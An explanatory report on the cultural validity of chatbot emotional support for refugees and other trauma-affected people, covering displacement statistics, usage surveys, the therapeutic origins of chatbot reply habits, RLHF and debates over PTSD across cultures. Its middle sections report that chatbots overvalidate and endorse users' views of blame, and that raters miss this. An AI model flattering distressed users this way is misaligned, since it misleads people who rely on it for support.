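# Cultural validity of AI emotional support for trauma-affected populations

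## What does it mean for emotional support to be culturally valid?

Emotional support is the help people give someone in distress, outside formal treatment, by listening, acknowledging their feelings and suggesting ways to get through the next day. In the past few years, many people have begun to seek it from chatbots, which tend to give support in a style heavily influenced by Western psychotherapy. A form of support is culturally valid to the degree that people of a given culture understand it as its providers intend and are helped by it in the way intended. For chatbots, this raises the question of whether their style suits, for example, a Sudanese farmer in a camp in Chad or an Afghan teenager in Iran.

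Psychologists call a test valid when it measures what it was built to measure. Similarly, emotional support can be called valid for a group to the degree that it serves that group well. The same fluent, kind reply could serve Syrian women in Lebanon well and Syrian men in Germany badly.

### Displaced people and the shortage of care

A trauma-affected population is a group many of whose members have lived through war, persecution, disaster or similar events, whether or not they have a disorder. The clearest case is displaced people, who include refugees, asylum seekers and people forced to flee within their own country. *Figures at a glance*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), gives preliminary figures for the end of June 2026: 118.2 million displaced people, of whom 69.4 million were still in their own countries, 41.7 million were refugees and 8.6 million were waiting for an asylum decision.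 (The parts add up to slightly more than the total because some Palestine refugees in Gaza belong to two categories.) The total was down from 123.2 million at the end of 2024, and UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) reports that the fall during 2025 was the first in a decade.

Most displaced people live far from the countries where companies build chatbots. Low- and middle-income countries host 71 per cent of refugees, and 65 per cent of refugees live in a country that borders their own. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* reports that 70 per cent have been in exile for five years or more. After that long, a person may speak the host country's language and have picked up some of the vocabulary of aid workers, so country of origin is only a rough guide to how someone thinks about suffering.

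Distress is common in this population, and mental disorders are less so. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Refugee and migrant mental health* (2025) lists anxiety, sadness, hopelessness, poor sleep, anger and physical pains among the usual reactions, and adds that they ease with time for most people. Separation from family, uncertain legal status, bad housing and the threat of deportation can keep causing distress after people have fled. Some people develop depression, anxiety disorders or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which doctors define by re-experiencing, avoidance and a lasting sense of threat after a traumatic event. Surveys suggest that depression is about 33 per cent more common among refugees than among the people living around them, according to the UN General Assembly's *Mental health and psychosocial support* (2025), a progress report that WHO prepared.

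Specialists are scarce where most of these people live. The same UN General Assembly report gives a global median of 13.5 mental health workers per 100,000 people, with fewer than 3 in lower-income countries and more than 60 in high-income ones. Even so, UNHCR's *2025 Public Health Global Review* (2026) counts just over a million mental health and psychosocial consultations in 2025. It also reports that 92 per cent of camps and settlements with more than 25,000 refugees have a mental health professional, although one professional for 25,000 people is only four per 100,000.

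Severe illness takes up much of clinics' time. In the 21 countries whose refugee clinics share a record system, epilepsy and chronic psychosis made up 61 per cent of consultations for mental, neurological and substance use conditions. Depression and anxiety accounted for 13 per cent, and PTSD and acute stress for 6 per cent. A person who comes in with a tight chest may well be recorded as having a chest complaint. Aid agencies fill some of the gap by training non-clinicians to deliver short psychological programmes, but the number trained fell by 21 per cent in 2025, and funding cuts disrupted essential mental health services in countries including Ethiopia, South Sudan and Tanzania.

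WHO notes that language barriers, lack of awareness and worries about confidentiality keep many people from using the services that do exist. The case for chatbots starts with these barriers, since a chatbot costs little, works at night, produces text in many languages and can be used without a neighbour seeing the person in a waiting room.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

The word "chatbot" can refer to two different kinds of program. A scripted chatbot uses fixed rules to choose prewritten messages. For example, a user who taps a button marked "I can't sleep" receives the message about sleep. A generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes its replies with a large language model, a statistical model trained on a large amount of text. The model builds each reply piece by piece from likely continuations.

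A translator and a clinician from the user's community can check every message in a scripted program for cultural validity before anyone receives it. Nobody can do that for a generative chatbot, because its replies do not exist until the user writes. But a generative chatbot can respond to what the person wrote, including things that no scriptwriter foresaw.

Scripted programs often include exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works by changing patterns of thought and behaviour. Some organisations offer these programs as guided self-help, with brief support from a person who need not be a clinician. Researchers have run trials of apps and scripted programs with displaced people, but we know of no trial of a generative chatbot with refugees. A good result for a checked script or a human therapist is therefore at best indirect evidence about a language model.

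### Comprehension, concept and benefit

Take an invented case. A woman fled her town last year and now lives in a settlement across the border. One night she writes to a generative chatbot:

> My chest is tight again tonight. My mother and my son are still on the other side. I eat, and I do not know if they eat.

A typical reply would tell her that her anxiety is understandable, offer a grounding exercise, remind her to look after herself and suggest that she talk to a mental health professional. Whether this reply is culturally valid for her depends on whether she understands the words as intended, whether the concepts it uses exist for her, and whether it helps.

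Comprehension is the easiest of these to address. "Grounding" means focusing on things one can see and touch, but a word-for-word translation may give her a sentence about soil. "Mental health professional" may be translated as "a doctor for mad people," which changes the meaning. Researchers can easily check for such errors by asking users to explain the reply's advice in their own words.

The same difficulty arises when the program interprets her message. A tight chest can be a sign of heart disease or panic. It can also be an idiom of distress, a way of expressing suffering that members of a culture share and understand, often in bodily, social or spiritual terms. English speakers use one when they talk of a broken heart. A program that mistakes an idiom for a symptom sends a grieving woman to a clinic unnecessarily, and one that makes the opposite mistake may miss a heart attack.

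The question of concept remains even when the translation is perfect. Calling her state "anxiety" treats the tightness in her chest as something inside her that she can learn to manage. She may instead think that her chest is tight because her son may be hungry, and that the remedy is news of him. A well-translated sentence about anxiety could then describe nothing she recognises. The advice to look after herself could even do harm. Her message suggests that she is ashamed of eating while her family may not be, and to someone in that position self-care can sound like permission to forget them. Psychiatrists and anthropologists have long argued over whether PTSD and depression name the same conditions everywhere, which is the question of concept applied to diagnoses. The gap may not always be wide, since fear and grief probably take broadly similar bodily forms in most human groups.

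Benefit concerns what happens afterwards, such as whether she sleeps, her chest loosens, or she contacts a service that traces missing relatives. Researchers usually report benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people who used a program score 3 points lower on a depression scale than people who did not, and the standard deviation is 6 points, the effect size is 0.5. About 0.2 usually counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At 0.5, the average person in the treated group does better than roughly 69 per cent of the comparison group.

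Benefit doesn't always accompany the other two. Slow breathing might ease her chest even if she thinks the talk of anxiety is nonsense, and a reply in her own idiom might please her without helping. One could therefore reasonably argue that comprehension and concept matter only insofar as they produce benefit.

This argument depends on measuring benefit, which researchers generally do with a questionnaire whose words and concepts may not fit the person answering. If the questions are about how often a woman has felt "down" or "on edge", but she would describe her distress as sensations in her chest, her score may stay flat while she improves, or fall because she has learned which answers the interviewer expects. Researchers therefore need to check that she understands the questions and that the concepts fit her experience before they can interpret her score as a measure of benefit.

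The division is also useful in practice, because each kind of failure needs a different fix. Poor comprehension needs better translation, a missing concept needs a different explanation of the problem, and a lack of benefit may need a different method. Such fixes are called cultural adaptation, which means systematically changing a treatment's language, examples, concepts, goals or methods to fit a group.

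### Who is known to use chatbots for support

Most of what researchers know about the users of these systems comes from populations that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These populations have also supplied most of psychology's research subjects and are the best represented in AI training data. Researchers cannot tell from WEIRD samples alone whether a finding holds for everyone.

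*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of countries so far, a November 2025 survey of 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. Overall, 28.9 per cent said they had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, ranging from about 20 per cent in France to 59 per cent in the United Kingdom. Users' most common purpose was managing stress and anxiety (49.4 per cent), and 17.6 per cent sought company to relieve loneliness. They most valued the chatbot's constant availability, low cost and lack of judgement.

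The national percentages should be treated with some caution because the respondents came from an online panel, and each country had between 184 and 200 users, which suggests that the recruiters kept screening people until they had roughly 200. In Britain, 184 of 312 people were users, or 59 per cent. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a 2026 policy brief, cites a figure of about 37 per cent for British adults and warns that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

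Amat-Lefort and colleagues also asked users to paste in their most recent request for support, and 731 did. Only 267 of these texts concerned wellbeing or relationships. Another 158 were about productivity or general knowledge, 93 were about physical health, and 213 were mostly filler or refusals. The wellbeing texts fell into five topics: stress, conflict in relationships, family and caregiving, loneliness, and trauma and mental health. The invented message above would fit at least two of these, which suggests that such topics are a crude guide to what a person needs.

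Country of residence accounted for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how users rated the chatbots' benefits, trustworthiness and usefulness. But the survey covered seven rich Western countries, which is too narrow a range to conclude that culture matters little. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call for work beyond Western contexts. They also suggest that Britons and Americans may have given warmer ratings partly because the chatbots work better in English.

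*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey paper, reports that between 24 and 47 per cent of adults have used language models for mental health support, depending on the study. Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to a poll reported in Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 270 people in 29 countries, all regular ChatGPT users, so their sample cannot show how common the practice is. One of the few figures from a lower-income country comes from an insurer, which found that 29 per cent of Filipinos regularly use AI to manage their mental health, against 21 per cent of people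 globally, according to the news article *When reaching out feels difficult, Filipinos turn to AI for comfort*. These surveys asked different questions and selected their respondents differently, so I would not rank countries by them.

We know of no survey of refugees' own use of chatbots, so use by displaced people is largely unmeasured, although *AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews the wider field. The Western surveys are a weak basis for estimating this use, because the chatbot users in them tend to be better educated than non-users and to rate their own social status higher, while many displaced people have lost their income and status.

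If someone runs such a survey, heavy chatbot use among displaced people may be poor evidence that the support is culturally valid. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 1,343 users from the seven-country sample and found that better-educated and higher-income people needed to trust a chatbot before they used it much. Older people and people of lower socioeconomic status did not need that trust, because practical advantages such as round-the-clock availability were enough. Displaced people seem likely to behave like the second group, given how few alternatives they have.

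## What does a chatbot do when someone in distress writes to it, and where do those habits come from?

Chatbots answer distress in a fairly uniform way. The pattern is easiest to see in a full reply to the woman with the tight chest, whose mother and son are still across the border. The reply below is fictional, like her message, but its sentences are of a common kind:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds like you're carrying a lot of fear and guilt tonight, and it makes sense that you feel that way. Eating doesn't mean you've forgotten them. You could try breathing in for four counts and out for six. It's okay to step back from the news and take care of yourself. If the tightness keeps coming back, a therapist can help, and if you ever feel unsafe, please call a crisis line.

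Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reply to 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. The model answered each post three times, and two other language models marked which of nine behaviours each reply contained. Acknowledging a feeling, calming the person and affirming their worth each appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of replies. Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology and gently questioning the person's moral judgement each appeared in 68 to 85 per cent.

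### Where each part of the reply comes from

The woman's message doesn't name a feeling. She mentions her chest, the whereabouts of two people and a fact about food, and the chatbot answers with "fear and guilt". This habit of naming the emotion behind a person's words comes mostly from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy in the 1940s and 1950s. Rogers held that people recover when a therapist offers them empathy, unconditional acceptance and honesty about the therapist's own reactions. His followers show empathy by listening for the feeling behind a statement and saying it back. Programmers borrowed the technique early. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a scripted chatbot that imitated a Rogerian therapist because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

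Reflecting feelings in this way makes sense if suffering is basically an emotion inside one person, if saying it aloud helps (which researchers dispute), and if it is acceptable for a stranger to say it. The chatbot may also guess wrong, since the woman could be angry or could think of her state as an illness.

"It makes complete sense that you feel that way" is validation, which also goes back to Rogers. Marsha Linehan, another American psychologist, later made it a formal technique in dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed for suicidal patients, many of whom had grown up hearing that their emotions were wrong. Validation suits someone who doubts her own reactions, but few mothers need a stranger to confirm that worrying about a hungry son is reasonable. Such a mother might take the sentence as ordinary politeness or find it odd.

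Some users notice how often chatbots validate their feelings. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people in several parts of the world who had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Pi for mental health support. One of them, a 24-year-old in France whom the researchers call Nour, laughed about how often ChatGPT wrote "that's understandable". These chatbots are now several generations old, so the study is early evidence of what users encountered and a poor guide to how often it happens today. Validation still seems to matter to people. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, lists it with reflective questions and companionship among the main ways users get support from a chatbot. People in those discussions also disagree about when validation starts to feed a delusion.

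"Eating doesn't mean you've forgotten them" is a reframing, a habit that comes from CBT, which the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s. Beck argued that people's interpretations of events drive much of their distress, so a therapist should help them test those interpretations against the evidence. This works well on exaggerated thoughts, but "I do not know if they eat" is true, and rethinking it won't change that. The chatbot instead reframed a thought the woman never wrote, that eating is a betrayal. That may be a good guess, but a competent CBT therapist who met an accurate worry would probably turn to solving the problem, for example by asking how she might get news. The chatbot's mistake is reframing automatically, which CBT does not require.

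The breathing exercise comes from treatments for anxiety and probably works across cultures better than the rest, since slow breathing should act on most bodies in much the same way. The way a chatbot presents the exercise may still be culturally unfamiliar. Farah, a woman of Iranian descent living in Switzerland, told Song and colleagues that ChatGPT recommended a Western kind of meditation when the only meditation she knew was prayer.

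Advice about self-care has several sources. Doctors used the term for what patients do to manage their own illnesses, Black American activists such as Audre Lorde gave it a political meaning, and the wellness industry marketed it to the general public. Chatbots also often recommend "boundaries" to people in conflict with relatives. That term comes partly from family therapists of the 1960s and 1970s, who used it for the divisions between members of a household. Self-help books later used it to mean limits on what other people may ask of you. Both kinds of advice rest on the idea that a person's welfare is separate from her family's and can sometimes rightly come first. Telling a woman to "step back from the news" when it may be her only link to her son is close to telling her to let go of him.

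Aditi, a 24-year-old in India, ran into this assumption. She told Song and colleagues that the chatbot's advice did not account for how her family differed from a Western one and would not have worked at home. The assumption can also be welcome. Mina, a bisexual woman in South Korea whose parents made hostile remarks about gay people, thought ChatGPT might be more accepting because of its American background. Chatbots do not always recommend self-care, either. When Ashwini, a student-age user in the United States, was overwhelmed by work, ChatGPT kept offering her productivity tips. She said her friends would have known that she needed rest.

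The closing referral to a therapist and a crisis line follows suicide-prevention practice, in which a helper who is not a clinician asks about danger and then connects the person to a clinician. The referral assumes that a service exists, and that the person can reach it, get help there in their own language, and has no reason to fear it. Few people in lower-income countries can reach such a service. Umar, a 24-year-old in Nigeria, described ChatGPT's suggestion of a therapist as a European convention. "We don't really have therapists here," he said, adding that if you asked Nigerians for support, they would first tell you to pray.

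A referral also protects the company. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals (OpenAI, 2025). A referral can still be sincere, but this protection gives developers a reason to include one even when it is useless to the user.

The fictional reply offers no practical help. WHO recommends that field workers use psychological first aid after disasters, which it summarizes as "look, listen and link". Workers check for urgent needs, listen without pressing anyone to talk, and link people to information, services and their relatives. Someone following this guidance would ask where the boy was last seen and who was with him, mention the Red Cross and Red Crescent service that traces missing family members, and make sure that the tight chest was not a heart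 problem. Western-trained professionals had a large part in writing this guidance too. The chatbot's reply is therefore wrong partly because it comes from the wrong Western tradition, that of the therapist's consulting room, where the client already has food and a safe place to sleep.

### How the habits get into a model

A chatbot's habits begin in the text developers train it on. When someone describes a tight chest and a bad night, the English-language web is likely to offer counselling sites, advice columns, self-help articles and comments by people who have read them, and the model learns to respond in the same way. The training text contains far less of what an aunt in Darfur says to her niece, because such conversations are rarely written down. Jiho, a 23-year-old in South Korea, told Song and colleagues that he thought of ChatGPT's answers as neutral, a "normal distribution of human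 responses", and also that using it was "like chatting with a person in California". Researchers have since measured such cultural leanings in models directly.

People then teach the model which replies to favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The raters follow the company's rules. Song and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers as saying "we write the labeling instructions", and add that raters often disagree and that standard methods treat the disagreement as noise and use the majority's choice.

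A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer a reply that names the woman's feelings (A) and 30 per cent prefer one that offers a prayer for her son (B). The usual scoring model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A 70 per cent preference gives a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by up to $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, two replies that started out equally likely end up at odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. Almost a third of the raters wanted the prayer, and users would practically never see it.

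In practice, training stops well before this limit. A scoring model can also learn that users want different things, if the raters include these different kinds of users and the conversation contains some sign of who is writing. A Nigerian who writes to ChatGPT in English may give few such signs.

### What raters fail to notice

Preference ratings can only reward or penalise what raters see. To test this, Chi and colleagues sorted their nine behaviours into three groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing behaviours comfort the person, and reframing behaviours offer a different view of events. Endorsing behaviours agree with the person's account of who is to blame or what someone intended, or intensify their emotions. One example of endorsing is "They clearly don't respect you." The three endorsing behaviours were less common than the others and appeared in 19 to 40 per cent of replies.

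GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, with no added instruction, as the writer's close friend, and as the writer's therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend endorsed more (0.21) and reframed slightly less (0.08), while the therapist reframed more (0.22) and endorsed slightly less (0.10). These effects are small, but each instruction was only two short sentences long. Venting posts drew more endorsing than posts asking for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations.

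The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, with about three people rating each reply. Two annotators from a counselling programme had also coded 60 of these replies. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both annotators had marked. The lay raters scored the three kinds of reply almost equally for helpfulness, with 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the plain version.

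This is weaker evidence of a blind spot specific to endorsing than it may seem. The same raters caught only 67 per cent of the reframing, against 60 per cent of the endorsing, and 30 cases are too few to show whether that difference is real. Even the two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsing (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles, and nobody measured how those replies would have made the people who wrote the posts feel.

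The flat helpfulness scores still matter for training. If raters like an endorsing reply as much as a reframing one, training on their preferences won't discourage endorsing, and if they find agreement slightly more pleasant, training will reward it. Something like this may already have happened. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) built a test called MindEval with clinical psychologists. They list "overvalidation" among the faults of current systems, and the 12 models they tested averaged below 4 points out of 6.

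The endorsing category also has a cultural side. A counsellor who hears one half of a quarrel between friends has good reason to stay neutral. But if a woman writes that soldiers burned her street, neutrality about blame could sound like doubt, and Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be right for someone who has suffered an injustice. Ordinary reassurance causes a different problem. An aunt might well tell the woman, "Your son is eating, his grandmother is with him." Under the annotators' instructions, a reply is endorsing if it presents a guess about how things will turn out as fact. Read literally, that rule comes close to covering the aunt's sentence, although she is contradicting the woman's fear. All the lay raters lived in the United States, and the annotators came from an American university. Raters in Khartoum or Kabul might draw the line between comfort and endorsement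 somewhere else.

### What the companies ask of their models, and whom they consult

Developers also shape replies with written rules, which can guide raters or another model that grades replies. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current edition, dated October 2026, as resting on five values, including facilitating human agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI has also added a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

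This allows a model to adapt to culture but doesn't settle whose norms are relevant. For the woman in the settlement, they could be those of her home town, the host country or the aid agency's clinic. The chatbot can judge only from her words, which don't mention any religious faith.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, though he regretted the loss of the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". He also quoted a passage in which OpenAI says it wants its models to consider what a user would choose on reflection, including that a harder choice may better serve the user's deeper commitments, but not to make that choice for them. A mother who skips meals to send money across the border may be making such a choice. Under this rule a chatbot could mention the risk to her health but should not assume that she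 would put herself first if she thought about it longer.

Most of OpenAI's guidance on distress dates from October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and changed how ChatGPT handles psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI also added to the Model Spec that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. Respecting relationships could soften a model's advice about setting boundaries. The rule on ungrounded beliefs is harder to apply across cultures, because a model has to decide whether a woman who says her dead father visits her at night is deluded or grieving in a way her neighbours would recognise.

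Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the two, describing the constitution as more about character and virtue than rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic lets Claude support a person who relies on it emotionally, as long as Claude shows that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app in 2025 were mostly a list of things to avoid, such as instructions for suicide or self-harm.

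Outside testing has focused on emergencies. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The newer models responded much better to obvious suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania. A user who writes about a tight chest and an absent son would not count as being in this kind of crisis.

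Clinicians contribute mainly by writing the criteria for such tests. OpenAI built HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) identifies 610 of those conversations, about 12 per cent, as relevant to mental health, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cite HealthBench when they describe new models. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on MentalHealthBench, which covers everyday stress as well as emergencies (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also mentions the company's standing Global Physician Network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

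The panel's physicians come from sixty countries, but we can't tell from this how many of them treat mental illness or have worked with displaced people. Medical schools in very different places also teach much the same psychiatry, so an international panel can still share one account of what distress is. Requiring a licence also excludes the imams, pastors, healers and older relatives whom many people would go to first.

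### Which of these habits are distinctively Western?

People everywhere console one another, and did so long before psychotherapy existed. Song and colleagues draw on the psychiatrists Jerome and Julia Frank, who compared healing practices across cultures and found four common features: a trusting relationship with the healer, a setting reserved for healing, an explanation of the suffering that both people believe, and a ritual that both expect to relieve it. Both a session of Rogerian therapy and a visit to a shrine have all four.

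On this account, the culturally specific parts of a chatbot's reply are mostly the content of its explanation and ritual. It attributes what the woman feels in her chest to her emotions and offers counted breathing, where a religious relative might call it a trial set by God and offer a verse to recite. Both would also tell her, in some form, that she is not alone. However, the Franks also require both people to believe the explanation, which is a demanding condition. If a chatbot talks of anxiety to someone who does not think in those terms, only one side of the conversation is using that explanation, and the breathing may lose some of its effect.

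Reframing comes only partly from CBT. Beck and his co-workers traced their ideas back to the Stoic philosophers, and Buddhist and Islamic teachers have long urged people to see misfortune differently. CBT added the procedure of treating a thought as a hypothesis and testing it. Advice to accept a loss as God's will also changes how a person sees it, but it relies on the authority of a shared faith, which a chatbot cannot easily claim.

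Three habits look more closely tied to the modern West, and especially to its educated middle classes: naming a stranger's private feelings unasked, treating family duty as a burden to limit, and referring people with ordinary sorrow to a paid professional. Many people in Ohio or Yorkshire would also find them strange. The habits spread with therapy and its vocabulary, so an Afghan graduate who has worked for an aid agency may be comfortable with them even if her grandfather is not.

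Some people need more than one explanation of their distress. Firuza, a Central Asian woman living in South Korea, told Song and colleagues that she saw two psychologists, one who understood distress as people did in her home country and another who understood her life in South Korea. She also found that ChatGPT's relationship advice did not fit the norms she had grown up with. Many displaced people are in a similar position but rarely have even one psychologist.

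Changing the wording would not fix everything users found missing. Jiho said he could believe a friend's or relative's advice because they sincerely want to help, whereas ChatGPT "is not responsible for its solutions or suggestions". A neighbour who tells the woman that her son will come may be wrong, but if he does not come, the neighbour will have to face her in the morning.

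## Are PTSD and depression the same conditions everywhere?

Telling a woman that her tight chest is anxiety, or that a therapist can help with what she has been through, assumes that the conditions therapists treat exist where she comes from, in roughly the form psychiatrists describe. Psychiatrists take most of those descriptions from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), now in its fifth edition, and WHO's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh. PTSD entered the DSM in 1980, after American veterans of the Vietnam War and their doctors campaigned for it. By the 1990s aid agencies were looking for it in Bosnia and Rwanda. The evidence on whether PTSD existed there comes from interviews, surveys and clinics run by people.

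### Kleinman's category fallacy

In 1977, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman made the standard objection to diagnosing people in several countries by one set of criteria, a kind of research that WHO had pioneered. The best-known project followed 1,202 people with schizophrenia in nine countries, according to a short history of the dispute in *Global Mental Health Research*.

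Kleinman's argument, applied to depression, begins with psychiatrists in Boston choosing, from everything their unhappy patients report, a short list of symptoms that identifies a fairly uniform group. They translate the list and train interviewers abroad until any two of them reach the same diagnosis for the same person. The interviewers find people in Taipei who fit the list, and the researchers conclude that depression occurs there too. But the list misses anyone whose misery takes another form. The researchers also never learn whether the matching symptoms belong together in Taipei, trouble anyone there, or lead to the same outcome as in Boston. Agreement between interviewers doesn't show that the diagnosis is valid in Taipei, because they can agree on a category that means nothing there.

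The best illustration comes from the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere, and Kleinman later borrowed it. Some South Asian men suffer from dhat, a state of weakness and worry that they attribute to losing semen. A psychiatrist in Colombo could list its symptoms, translate them into English, train interviewers and report what percentage of American men have semen-loss disorder. Many tired, worried Americans would qualify, but Americans would not think the survey was evidence of a new disease.

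The category fallacy is applying a diagnosis in another culture without showing that it is valid there, so the diagnosis may still prove valid when tested. At a clinic in Hunan, Kleinman interviewed 100 patients whom Chinese doctors had diagnosed with neurasthenia, or weakness of the nerves, and found that 87 met American criteria for major depression. Many felt better on antidepressants, but fewer stopped seeking help. Kleinman thought this was because the drugs did not resolve their problems at work and at home. The American diagnosis predicted the response to the drugs but left out much of the illness, including these problems.

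Jenkins, Kleinman and Good later pointed out that the American definition of depression presupposes a Western division between mind and body, because it treats depression as a disorder of mood with bodily symptoms attached. *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirmayer, 2001) reviewed the research and found that patients everywhere express distress through bodily symptoms. People are therefore wrong when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that Westerners feel distress in the mind and everyone else feels it in the body.

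A similar mistake concerns emotional vocabulary. The British psychiatrist Julian Leff took a Western list of emotion words to non-Western communities, found fewer equivalents than in English, and concluded that people there distinguished less finely between emotions. *Transcultural Psychiatry*, a history of the field, explains that critics saw this as a clear case of the category fallacy because the communities may have made fine distinctions between states that were not on Leff's list.

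### Trauma programmes in war zones

Derek Summerfield, a psychiatrist who treated torture survivors in London, made a related argument against aid agencies. *The Impact of War and Atrocity on Civilian Populations* (Summerfield, 1996), which was addressed to those agencies, criticised trauma projects and set out principles for better ones. *A Critique of seven assumptions behind psychological trauma programmes in war-affected areas* (Summerfield, 1999) extended the criticism to programmes in Bosnia and Rwanda that cost millions of dollars and had the backing of UNICEF and WHO.

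According to Summerfield, the people who ran these programmes assumed that war traumatises people as well as making them suffer, that people respond to extreme events in basically the same way, and that Western psychology describes this response correctly. They therefore expected many survivors to need professional help and to do better if they voiced their emotions. They also assumed that some groups need to be singled out as vulnerable, that quick intervention can prevent later mental illness and even wars, and that local workers may themselves be traumatised.

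Summerfield believed that "for the vast majority of survivors posttraumatic stress is a pseudocondition". He thought the diagnosis turned a political and moral catastrophe into a technical problem, which flattered the outside experts who claimed to have the solution. In his account, survivors had their own priorities, and those who recovered did so through families, neighbours and shared customs, all of which modern armies deliberately attack.

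Part of this critique is now close to the standard view. WHO expects most distress among people who have fled to ease with time. Summerfield's claim that PTSD is a pseudocondition for nearly all survivors is much stronger, and he gave weaker evidence for it. He pointed out that nobody had shown that war-affected populations were asking for imported therapies. That is a fair criticism of an agency that never consulted them, but people rarely ask for a service they have never heard of.

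The American journalist Ethan Watters brought such arguments to a wide readership in *Crazy Like Us* (2010). In Hong Kong, Watters reports, the psychiatrist Sing Lee had been treating a small number of young women who starved themselves without fear of getting fat. After a schoolgirl died in 1994 and newspapers explained her death with American accounts of anorexia, Lee saw many more patients, and most spoke of a fear of fat. In Japan, companies selling antidepressants popularised the phrase "a cold of the heart" to suggest that low mood was a common and treatable illness. Watters also describes the foreign counsellors who flew into Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami and looked for symptoms inside individuals, although the psychologist Gaithri Fernando had found that Sri Lankans tended to describe the harm done by war and disaster as damage to their ties with other people.

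Watters goes further than Kleinman by suggesting that exporting a diagnosis can change how people fall ill. The Hong Kong story fits this idea but can't establish it, because the publicity would also have sent more existing sufferers to doctors and taught them which words to use, and dieting fashions were changing in those years too.

### The case for treating people anyway

In 2007 *The Lancet* published a series of papers on global mental health that addressed a different injustice, that most people with mental disorders in poor countries got no care. The contributors estimated that neuropsychiatric disorders made up about 14 per cent of the world's burden of disease, a measure that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. WHO surveys published in 2004 found that 76 to 85 per cent of people with serious disorders in less developed countries had received no treatment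 in the past year, compared with 35 to 50 per cent in developed ones. The series ended with a call to expand services, and its supporters later founded the Movement for Global Mental Health.

Vikram Patel, an Indian psychiatrist who helped lead the series, is hard to accuse of exporting Western categories, because he has also done research that started from local ones. In Zimbabwe in the 1990s, he and his colleagues built a questionnaire from the words Shona speakers used for distress, such as *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". Many people who described their distress this way also met criteria for depression or anxiety.

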